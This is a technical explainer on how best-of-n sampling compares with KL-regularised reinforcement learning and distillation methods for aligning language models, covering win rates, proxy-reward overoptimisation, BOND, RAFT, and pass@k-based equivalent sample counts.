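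*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, without ties, best-of-n and the tilted distribution coincide only if the actual reward has a maximum and the amounts by which answers fall short of it follow an exponential distribution. The reward is then a constant plus a multiple of log u. The two distributions stay close under small departures from the continuous case. If the base model has d equally likely answers whose rewards follow the same logarithmic curve, the KL between best-of-n and the tilted distribution is about n/[8(n−2)d²], which is less than 0.00002 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

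A logarithm changes quickly near zero and slowly near one. Moving from the bottom 1% to the bottom 2% raises log u as much as moving from the median to the very top. Best-of-n therefore uses much of its KL to avoid the worst answers and relatively little to favour excellent answers over good ones. How much this matters depends on what one wants to maximise.

### Almost optimal for win rate

Best-of-n does very well if the goal is a high win rate against the base model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that win rate is the natural goal when the reward comes from people's preferences. Preferences show which answer is better but not by how much, so any order-preserving change to the reward would fit them equally well.

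An answer at quantile u beats a fresh base answer with probability u. Maximising the win rate is therefore the same as maximising a reward equal to u, and the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu). The constant c is the same for all prompts and depends only on the KL allowed. Gui and colleagues found that this policy's win rate is never more than one percentage point above that of best-of-n, with the largest difference at n = 2. Their formulas give the following values:

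| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.46% | 98.46% |

The exception for several prompts doesn't apply here. Without ties, best-of-n has the same win rate and KL for every prompt, so shifting KL from one prompt to another gains nothing. Threshold-based rejection does worse at the same KL. At the 0.64 nats of best-of-4, its win rate is about 73.5%, because it treats all answers above the threshold alike. But it does better for the same average number of draws. With four draws on average, it wins 87.5% of the time, against 80% for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues draw the same contrast, and they leave open how best to combine the two methods when both KL and computation matter.

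Gui and colleagues assumed continuous rewards, which excludes ties. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, which have base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Counting ties as half a win, these answers have win rates of 15%, 60% and 95% against the base model. (The published example lists 30%, 75% and 95%, which doesn't fit the paper's own definition.) Best-of-2 gives the three answers with probabilities of 9%, 72% and 19%. The optimal policy at the same KL, 0.145 nats, gives them with probabilities of about 11.6%, 64.5% and 23.9%. Although these probabilities look quite different, the win rates are close, at 62.6% for best-of-2 and 63.2% for the optimal policy.

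The paper's charts show the same pattern over a range of n. The distributions follow clearly different paths, but their win rates at equal KL are almost the same. So a trained policy can have nearly the same win rate as best-of-n at the same KL and still give different answers. Rejection with a threshold is further from the optimum. Drawing until the answer is better than the worst one has a win rate of 65% at 0.36 nats, whereas best-of-3 reaches 68.3% at 0.32 nats.

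### Less close for average reward

Win rate does not measure how large the wins are, and best-of-n can be well below the optimum if the size of the reward matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, one of which is far better than the others but rare. The answers have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In the paper's chart, plain best-of-n is well below the optimal curve until n is about 50.

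Best-of-4 raises the probability of the middle answer from 20% to 50% and that of the best answer from 5% to 19%, so most of the added probability goes to the middle answer. This raises the average reward from the base model's 0.086 to 0.239, at a KL of 0.42 nats. At the same KL, the tilted distribution gives the best answer 34% of the time and makes the middle one slightly less likely than in the base model, for an average reward of 0.318. Best-of-4 achieves about two-thirds of the improvement possible at that KL. Best-of-50 returns the best answer 92% of the time and achieves about 99% of the improvement possible at its KL.

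At small n, best-of-n is suboptimal because it always prefers the middle answer to the worst one, although their rewards differ only slightly. If the two lower rewards were equal, this would be a pass/fail problem, and best-of-n would be optimal as long as it broke ties at random.

Soft best-of-n, described in the previous section, can get close to the optimum in such cases. It picks one of n sampled answers with probability proportional to e^(r/β), the same weighting that the tilted distribution applies to all possible answers. As n grows with β fixed, the sample becomes more representative and the output approaches the tilted distribution. Varying both β and n can therefore approximate the whole optimal curve as closely as desired.

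For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 1/3 and n = 100, this bound is 0.045 nats. At β = 0.1, getting the bound below 0.01 nats would take about 550,000 draws. The paper also proves that the gap can't in general shrink faster than 1/n. With few draws, soft best-of-n is therefore reliably close to the optimum only when the tilt is gentle (large β). As β approaches zero with n fixed, soft best-of-n becomes plain best-of-n.

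Softer selection can also improve true reward when the measured reward is only an estimate of what people want, though curves of measured reward against KL don't show this advantage. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives upper bounds on how far the true reward of soft and plain best-of-n falls short of the best possible policy's, and identifies conditions under which the bound for soft best-of-n is smaller. In its experiments, softening helped most when the reward model was poor.

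### The limit of long answers

Other results compare best-of-n with the tilted distribution as answers become longer. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, assumed that the base model samples each of an answer's m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They let the number of sampled answers grow exponentially with length, as n = e^(mδ), where δ is the KL allowed per token. They proved that, as m grows, the average reward per token of best-of-n approaches that of the optimal policy with a KL of mδ, and the KL between the two policies, divided by m, approaches zero.

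An example with two kinds of token makes this plausible. Suppose 30% of the base model's tokens are good, and the reward is the number of good tokens. The probability that a long answer of m tokens has 60% good tokens is roughly e^(−0.192m), where 0.192 is the two-outcome KL of 0.6 against 0.3. The best of e^(0.192m) draws should therefore have about 60% good tokens. The optimal policy with a KL of 0.192 nats per token makes each token good with probability 60%, so it gets about the same reward as best-of-n.

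At realistic lengths the agreement is only approximate. For m = 20 tokens, e^(0.192m) is about 47. The best of 47 draws averages about 10.7 good tokens, compared with 6 for the base model, and its true KL is about 2.8 nats. The optimal policy at 2.8 nats averages about 11.1 good tokens.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a policy with near-optimal average reward must be close to the optimal policy. If a policy stays within the KL limit and its average reward is at most ε below the best possible, its KL from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β, for any reward and any base model. But policies with a small KL between them can still differ visibly. In the win-rate example with three answers, the KL of best-of-2 from the optimal policy is only about 0.013 nats, although their probabilities for the middle answer differ by 7.5 percentage points.

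Real language models don't choose tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, which formally includes any model with a limited context. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, such as a penalty for repeated words, and this excludes a check on the final number of a mathematical solution. The chain rule already gives an exact answer for such a check at any length, so the more serious gap is graded judgements of a whole answer, such as how convincing an essay is.

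Evidence for finite n outside these special cases is weaker. Mroueh's upper bound on the KL between best-of-n and the tilted distribution contains a factor of 1/√n, but it also grows with e^(2M/β), where the rewards lie between −M and M. Tilting with this β can produce a KL of at most 2M/β, so e^(2M/β) must be at least n for the KL to reach the required log n. The whole bound then grows at least as fast as √n, so convergence doesn't follow from it.

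Yang and colleagues got more encouraging results from numerical experiments with randomly generated base distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible answers, the KL between best-of-n and the optimum was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 answers it stayed below 0.5. Random rewards seldom make one rare answer far better than all the others, so these experiments probably understate the gap on problems that have such an answer.

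The number of draws best-of-n needs also limits how useful the asymptotic results are in practice. In the example with good and bad tokens, raising the share of good tokens from 30% to 60% in a 500-token answer requires a KL of 96 nats. Best-of-n would need about 5 × 10^41 draws to reach that, although its reward for a given KL would be almost optimal. A trained policy can represent the same change by shifting each token's probability, and then needs only one draw per answer.

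## Do trained policies match best-of-n at equal KL in experiments?

When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have usually gotten less reward than best-of-n at the same KL. Policies trained to imitate best-of-n come closer to matching it. RLVR is harder to judge because accuracy comparisons between training methods don't include the KL, and a long answer can accumulate a large KL from changes that don't affect whether it passes.

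### PPO against best-of-n

The standard comparison is the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model and in some runs a 6-billion-parameter one. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n and reinforcement learning while tracking the gold score.

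They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, for the reinforcement learning. PPO has a similar clipping rule but estimates advantages with a second trained network instead of a group average. They penalised the KL in only one set of runs.

Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold score, measured as the gain over the base policy:

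best-of-n: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

PPO: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). The α term describes a steady gain as the policy moves away from the base, and the β term describes the growing loss as the policy exploits errors in the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the PPO curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The PPO curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to the base policy.

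The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It also correctly predicted the results of a later experiment with n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which was well outside that range.

In one of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. The best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curves closely, and by n = 30,000 the best draw was an answer about potholes that brought the gold score back up to 0.55.

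PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, and its gold score both rose and later declined at a higher KL. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n always samples from the base policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while each PPO update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the updates roughly quadrupled the KL. The formula they used for the KL of best-of-n can only overestimate it, so correcting any error would widen the gap.

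The missing KL penalty may account for part of the gap, since nothing in the PPO objective discourages high KL without one. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy score at a given KL. But the gold score at a given KL didn't measurably improve, and the penalty affected it much as early stopping would have. They used mostly default PPO settings and warn that the penalty result could be particularly sensitive to such choices.

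PPO also looks better if one compares the methods at equal proxy score instead of equal KL. At first, PPO had a lower gold score than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but it reached a higher peak gold score, though it used more KL.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues is now old, and it used a model in place of human judges. They saw visually similar results in a second setting, WebGPT, but present the details for only one of the two settings. Later papers rely heavily on this experiment. For example, Yang and colleagues cite it and one other study to support the claim that best-of-n often has a better reward–KL trade-off in practice than more sophisticated methods.

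### Why equal KL does not mean equal selection

Gao and colleagues concluded from their results that researchers should not use KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. A policy can change in ways that raise the KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

Suppose the base model opens half of its answers with one stock phrase and half with another, and the trained policy always uses the first. If the reward ignores the phrase, this change adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence without raising the reward. Ten independent habits of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than the 5.91 nats that the formula gives for best-of-1,000. Yet making some behaviour ten times as common, from 1% to 10% of answers, can add as little as 0.14 nats.

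Little of best-of-n's KL comes from irrelevant changes, because it selects among draws by reward alone. An irrelevant feature changes only if it correlates with the reward among the base model's answers. Training can also change features that don't correlate with the reward, because each update uses a limited number of samples and the weights that make one phrase more likely also affect many others.

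In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. By this rule, if three-quarters of a policy's KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward, the policy gains about half the reward that best-of-n would at the same KL. It would need about four times as much KL to match best-of-n.

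The objection rules out converting a policy's KL into a number of draws. A PPO policy at 10 nats has moved as far from the base model as best-of-60,000 sampling, but it hasn't necessarily undergone as much selection. The objection doesn't affect the efficiency claim, which concerns only how much reward a policy gets for its KL. Efficiency still matters to anyone who wants high reward without moving far from the base model.

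The KL of a trained policy must also be estimated from a limited sample of answers. Gui and colleagues point out that this estimation problem is very high-dimensional, and that training against the estimate may exploit its errors. In their experiments, the length of answers differed greatly between policies, but the estimated KL did not reflect this.

Policies that do equally well on reward minus KL can still differ in quality. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with KLQ, a new algorithm that learns to predict the eventual penalised reward of each possible next token. They trained models with about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues. The two algorithms did about equally well on reward minus KL, but a language model judge consistently preferred KLQ's answers.

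### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

Because best-of-n is so efficient, it makes sense to train a policy to produce the same distribution in a single draw. *BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation; Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this by minimising the divergence between the policy and the best-of-n distribution in both directions.

For one direction, training draws n answers from the base model, keeps the best and makes the policy more likely to produce it. This teaches the policy to cover everything that best-of-n might produce. For the other direction, training samples an answer from the policy and uses more draws from the base model to estimate the answer's quantile u, the share of base answers that score no higher. It then discourages answers that best-of-n would rarely return. The gradient for this second part is the same as in KL-penalised reinforcement learning with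 log u as the reward and a penalty of 1/(n−1), so imitating best-of-n is a kind of reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on rank.

Sessa and colleagues first tried this on XSum, a summarization task, with a T5 language model as the policy and n set to 4, 8 or 16. A policy trained to reduce both forward and backward KL divergence from best-of-n came close to it on both measures, while a policy trained to reduce only one stayed further away on the other.

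They also repeated the procedure with a small n, starting each round from the policy produced by the last. With n = 2, choosing the better of two answers from a policy that already matches best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so sixteen rounds of perfect imitation would give best-of-65,536. In the summarization experiments, the repeated version had essentially the same reward–KL trade-off as direct imitation with a fixed n, and it kept improving after the direct version had levelled off.

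For larger models, Sessa and colleagues used J-BOND, a version that needs less compute. Each step uses one answer from the current policy and two from an anchor, a policy whose weights are a moving average of the current policy's past weights. Training makes the better anchor answer more likely and penalises the policy's own answer if it scores below both. On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, they compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, run at four strengths of KL penalty from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND had a better reward–KL trade-off than all four REINFORCE runs.

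If J-BOND got a higher reward than REINFORCE at equal KL, then the REINFORCE runs had not reached the optimum of their own penalised objective, because no policy can beat that optimum at the same KL. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore fall short in such comparisons because of imperfect training, even when its objective includes the right penalty.

J-BOND also outscored REINFORCE on standard benchmarks, though here Sessa and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint rather than checkpoints at equal KL. J-BOND scored 54.2% on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and REINFORCE scored 45.4%. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, the scores were 31.2% and 26.6%. The gains were smaller on the harder MATH problems (28% against 26.8%) and on Big Bench Hard (54.1% against 53.3%).

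Beating REINFORCE doesn't mean that J-BOND matches best-of-n. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) compares several methods, including best-of-n itself, on summarization and on controlled generation, in which the model has to write text with a given property. Its method, vBoN, trains a policy to copy best-of-n by minimising only the second of the two divergences. Best-of-n was the most effective method overall. vBoN came closest to it but fell somewhat short, and it surpassed models trained with the usual KL-penalised objective. In controlled generation, vBoN was also on the best reward–KL curve more often than other methods.

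Gui and colleagues tried to imitate best-of-8 on a dialogue dataset. Fine-tuning the model on the winning answers is valid in theory, but it improved the model only marginally. Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight answers. Under best-of-n, the log-ratio of new to base probability is on average (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) nats higher for the best answer than for the worst. For n = 8 this difference is about 18.2 nats, and BoNBoN trains the policy toward it. The resulting model had a much higher win rate than other trained models whose answer lengths had changed equally little. Gui and colleagues used answer length to measure unintended change, so their chart doesn't directly show win rates at equal KL.

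### How much better than best-of-n could a policy be?

Best-of-n is not always optimal for average reward, so a well-trained policy could in principle beat it. If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution, one can calculate by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use an inequality from information theory that holds for any new policy and any positive number t:

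t × (gain in average reward) ≤ KL + log[average of e^(t(r−μ)) under the base model],

where μ is the base model's average reward. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the limit tightest gives

gain in average reward ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

The tilted distribution reaches this limit exactly when rewards are normal, since tilting then shifts the whole distribution upward without changing its width. One can compare it with the average of the highest of n normal draws:

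| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Gain of best-of-n, in units of σ | Highest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n gets between 91% and 94% of the possible gain in these cases, so a perfectly trained policy would beat it by about 10% at n = 4 and 6% at n = 1,000. Imperfect training could easily erase such small margins, and the experiments with PPO and REINFORCE suggest that it does. A trained policy could beat best-of-n by more if the rewards had a long upper tail.

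Aouad and colleagues were mainly interested in how much data the reward model needs. They model each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed true reward. They then prove that a reward model trained on M comparisons can't support a gain in true reward above

σ·√(2·min[KL, log(1 + 2aM)]),

where a is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More KL therefore stops helping once it exceeds roughly log(aM). Past that point, the number of comparisons limits the gain in true reward, and it does so for best-of-n and for trained policies alike.

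To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this curve had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a curve in log M, and the two are hard to tell apart over this range of M. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root.

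Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with tilting in place of best-of-n, and the fit was almost as good (R² = 0.991 for the smallest proxy). They describe tilting as an idealised form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. But they approximated it by reweighting the same 8,192 sampled answers, which makes it a case of soft best-of-n, and they did not update any policy's weights. The agreement shows that two selection rules respond similarly to the amount of preference data. They leave policy training to future work.

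### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics

With verifiable rewards, the closest counterpart to imitating best-of-n is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own passing answers. If the model fitted those answers exactly, one round would turn the base model into the filtered model, and further rounds would change nothing because every sampled answer would already pass.

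Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this method, which they call RAFT, with several reinforcement-learning algorithms. RAFT repeats the procedure, sampling new answers from the current model each time. A variant, RAFT++, also corrects for changes in the model between sampling and training, and clips large updates as PPO does. The researchers trained two models on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000, and sampled four answers per problem in the RAFT and GRPO runs. The accuracies are averages over three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench), with 16 answers per problem.

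| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, yet it finished within a percentage point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Training only on correct answers quickly reduced entropy, and the model then explored less.

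Xiong and colleagues also compared GRPO with plain Reinforce, which rewards each correct answer with +1 and each wrong one with −1. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four without any indication of what would have been better. GRPO skips such problems. Xiong and colleagues found that most of GRPO's gain over Reinforce came from this skipping, and that dividing by the standard deviation hardly mattered. Their own method, Reinforce-Rej, skips problems whose answers are all wrong or all right.

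On this evidence, repeated selection and imitation can achieve most of what GRPO achieves on these benchmarks. The accuracies are reported without each policy's KL, so we can't conclude from them that GRPO or RAFT matches best-of-n at equal KL. Xiong and colleagues report that Reinforce-Rej is more KL-efficient, reaching accuracy comparable to GRPO's with less movement from the starting model, but this compares training methods with one another rather than with best-of-n.

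The accuracies give a lower limit on the KL. For a set of problems, the average KL is at least the two-outcome KL between the average success rates before and after training. GRPO raised the Qwen model's accuracy on Math500 from 41.3% to 81.3%, which requires an average KL of at least 0.34 nats per problem. The limits are 0.38 nats for Minerva Math and 0.15 for Olympiad Bench. These limits are low partly because averaging hides differences between problems. If a policy goes from never solving half of the problems to always solving them, its KL on those problems is enormous, but the average success rate doesn't show it.

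### KL per token and KL per answer

Brown and colleagues note that the KL of a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. Each term is the KL between the two models' next-token distributions at one position in an answer written by the trained policy. Tiny differences per token can therefore add up to a very large KL over a long chain of reasoning.

A hypothetical trained policy that differs from its base by an average of 0.01 nats per token and writes 5,000-token answers has a KL of 50 nats per answer. For a question with p = 1%, the filtered model passes every time at a KL of 4.6 nats. Even if the trained policy also always passed, the other 45 nats would come from changing which of the correct answers it gives and how it words them.

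No best-of-n policy would have the same KL as the trained policy, because best-of-n can't exceed 4.6 nats on this question. One could still compare the two at equal success rates, where best-of-n would have a much lower KL. But a KL of 50 nats would not mean that training had supplied as much selection as best-of-n with e^50 draws, because the check gave every correct answer the same score.

KL values from different tasks are also hard to compare because answers differ in length. OpenAI's figure of about 10 nats for reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization would be 0.2 nats per token in a 50-token summary. The hypothetical reasoning policy has only a twentieth of that KL per token but five times the KL per answer. The best-of-n formulas all use KL per answer, so a per-token value has to be multiplied by the answer's length first.

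One can get the KL per answer from two perplexities. A model's perplexity on a text is e raised to minus the average log-probability that it gives each token. A lower perplexity means that the text is less surprising to the model. The procedure is to sample answers from the trained policy, calculate their perplexity under both models and apply

KL per answer ≈ (average number of tokens per answer) × ln(base perplexity / trained perplexity).

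If the trained policy's perplexity on its own answers is 1.300 and the base model's perplexity on the same answers is 1.313, the log of the ratio is about 0.01 nats per token. With 5,000 tokens per answer, the KL is about 50 nats.

The answers must come from the trained policy. Scoring the base model's answers would estimate the KL in the opposite direction, which can be very different. Each perplexity also has to be an average over all tokens in the sample, because averaging per answer first would give tokens in long answers too little weight. The perplexities must also be precise. In this example, an error of 0.001 in one of them would change the result by almost 4 nats, about as much as the filtered model's entire KL.

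### Does reinforcement learning stay close to its base?

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning avoids moving the policy unnecessarily far from the base, at least compared with supervised fine-tuning on fixed example answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained language models and robot-control models on new tasks with both methods. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning ended closer to the base policy in KL and preserved more of the old abilities, consistent with the link between KL and forgetting. They argue that many policies can solve a task and that reinforcement learning is biased toward those with the lowest KL from the base, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away.

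A plausible reason is that the two methods get their training answers from different sources. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the current policy has just produced, so it has little opportunity to adopt a completely different style. Supervised fine-tuning has to assign probability to all the example answers, which, as Lambert explains, spreads probability broadly and can disrupt what the model already knew.

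The bias found by Shenfeld and colleagues leaves RLVR closer to the base than supervised fine-tuning, but its KL from the base could still be far above log(1/p). This is a much weaker result than showing that RLVR reaches the filtered model, which is the limit of best-of-n as n grows. Dymetman's toy policies collapsed onto a few correct answers, which shows that policy-gradient training can settle well away from the filtered model.

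Neither the accuracies reported by Xiong and colleagues nor the KL comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues tests an RLVR policy against best-of-n at equal KL. The chain rule implies that the trained policy cannot beat best-of-n at equal KL on a single prompt, so an experiment could only measure how far it falls short. That would require enough base-model samples to estimate the base model's success rate p on each prompt, along with the trained policy's success rate P and its KL per answer. The shortfall, in nats, is the amount by which that KL exceeds the two-outcome KL between P and p.

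## How many base-model samples is a trained policy worth?

Comparing a trained policy with best-of-n doesn't require measuring KL. A policy's equivalent n is the number of base-model samples that best-of-n, with a perfect check, would need to pass as often as a single answer from the policy. It depends only on success rates, so it ignores the changes in wording and habit that can add a lot to a policy's KL. The equivalent n is easy to calculate and interpret for a single problem, but researchers usually publish averages over a benchmark, and an equivalent n calculated from averages may not describe any problem in the benchmark.

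### From pass@k to an equivalent n

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) noted in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that pass@k is also the success rate of best-of-k when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the answer. With graded rewards, the counterpart of pass@k is the average highest reward among k samples, which Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) call max@K in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*.

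Suppose the base model passes a problem with probability p and the trained policy passes it with probability P. The equivalent n is the solution of 1 − (1−p)^n = P, which is

n = log(1−P) / log(1−p).

Chen and colleagues printed three example problems with Codex's success rate on each. The last column below shows how many base-model samples a hypothetical trained policy would be worth if it passed each problem 95% of the time.

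| Task for the program | Codex's success rate | Equivalent n at P = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | 1.3 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 16 |
| Unscramble text whose letters were rotated in groups of three | 0.5% | 598 |

On a single problem, the equivalent n is the same however many answers are drawn. Since 1−P equals (1−p)^n, the chance that K trained answers all fail is (1−p)^(nK), so K draws from the trained policy are as likely to include a correct answer as nK draws from the base model. If training lowered the pass rate, n is below 1. If the policy always passes, no finite n is enough. When P is close to 1, n is very sensitive to it, and raising P from 99% to 99.9% increases n by half.

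The trained policy's KL on that problem is at least the true KL of best-of-n at the equivalent n.

### Estimating pass@k from a sample

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw N answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k from these two numbers. Chen and colleagues proposed the estimator that most later papers use:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 answers, of which 2 are correct, there are 120 ways to choose 3 answers, and 56 of these contain no correct one. The estimate of pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every choice of k contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. The sample must contain at least k answers.

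Substituting c/N for p in 1 − (1−p)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. If p is 20%, the true pass@3 is 48.8%. Over many samples of 10 answers, this simple method averages 45.1%, because a sample with too few correct answers lowers the estimate by more than a sample with too many raises it. The estimator of Chen and colleagues averages exactly 48.8%, because k answers chosen from the sample without replacement are k independent draws from the model.

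### Why averages over a benchmark mislead

Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy and half are hard. The base model passes the easy ones 50% of the time and the hard ones 0.1% of the time. One training run raises the pass rate on the easy problems to 100% and leaves the hard ones unchanged. Another raises the pass rate on the hard problems to 50.1% and leaves the easy ones unchanged.

| | Run that perfects the easy problems | Run that improves the hard problems |
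|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 on easy problems | 100% | 50% |
| Pass@1 on hard problems | 0.1% | 50.1% |
| Benchmark pass@1 | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| Equivalent n from the averages | between 7 and 8 | between 7 and 8 |
| Equivalent n on easy problems | infinite | 1 |
| Equivalent n on hard problems | 1 | 695 |
| Minimum KL on easy problems (nats) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Minimum KL on hard problems (nats) | 0 | 2.77 |

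The base model's average is 49.96% at k = 7 and 50.20% at k = 8, so by average score both runs are worth between 7 and 8 draws, but neither is worth that on any individual problem. The run that perfected the easy problems supplied 0.69 nats of selection on each of them, which make up half of the benchmark, and none on the hard problems. The other run was worth nearly 700 draws on each hard problem.

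Yue and colleagues compare the same two quantities at a fixed k. They subtract the trained policy's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and call the difference the sampling efficiency gap. This avoids converting the comparison into a number of draws, but the gap is still a difference between averages, so it doesn't show which problems account for it.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) notes that reporting pass@k for a single problem is pointless, because it follows from pass@1. The shape of a benchmark's pass@k curve therefore depends entirely on how success rates vary between problems. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose plotting that variation directly with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model passes with probability at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds,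 with weight k(1−τ)^(k−1). At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 256, half of the weight is on thresholds below 0.27%, so pass@256 mostly reflects whether the model ever solves a problem rather than how reliably it does so.

Dragoi and colleagues applied this to OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems, using test problems that differed from the training problems. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 14.9% of them at least one time in five but only 1.1% at least four times in five. After GRPO training, these shares rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. Pass@1 rose from 8.3% to 17.9%, which doesn't show how much of the gain was in reliability.

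Even two Cover@τ curves don't show what happened to any particular problem. If training raised the success rate on one problem and lowered it on another so that the two rates swapped, the curve would stay the same. To find the equivalent n, one has to estimate both p and P for each problem and keep them paired.

Estimating p takes many samples when p is small. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of passes, so ten passes give p to within about a third, and the equivalent n to about the same accuracy. Collecting ten passes takes about 20 draws at p = 0.5 and about 10,000 at p = 0.001. If answers are 5,000 tokens long, the harder problem requires 50 million tokens. Getting within 10% takes about a hundred passes, and so ten times as many draws. It makes sense to sample each problem until it reaches a fixed number of passes, so that most of the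 draws go to the hard problems.

On some problems, none of the base model's answers will pass. With 1,024 answers and p = 0.001, this happens 36% of the time. If none of the 1,024 pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.3%. If the trained policy passes half of the time, its equivalent n on that problem is then at least about 240. Reporting this lower limit is better than dropping the problem or treating p as zero.

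### Guessing

An automatic check on the final answer also passes lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that many of these studies use, are integers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly in this range would be right 0.1% of the time, which is too little to notice in pass@1. In 1,024 attempts, it would have a 64% chance of guessing right at least once.

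The problem is worse when there are fewer possible answers. In one OMEGA task studied by Dragoi and colleagues, the test answers had only 30 distinct values, and the base model's pass@k reached 100% by 8,192 attempts. Uniform guessing among 30 values would find the right answer within 100 attempts 97% of the time, so a perfect score at 8,192 attempts is no evidence of reasoning.

Guessing raises the base model's pass@k far more than the trained policy's pass@1, so the equivalent n comes out too low. Suppose the base model cannot solve an AIME problem but guesses the answer correctly once in a thousand tries, and the trained policy solves it properly 90% of the time. The equivalent n is about 2,300, although no number of base-model samples would produce a real solution. An estimated p no higher than the rate for blind guessing should therefore count as zero.

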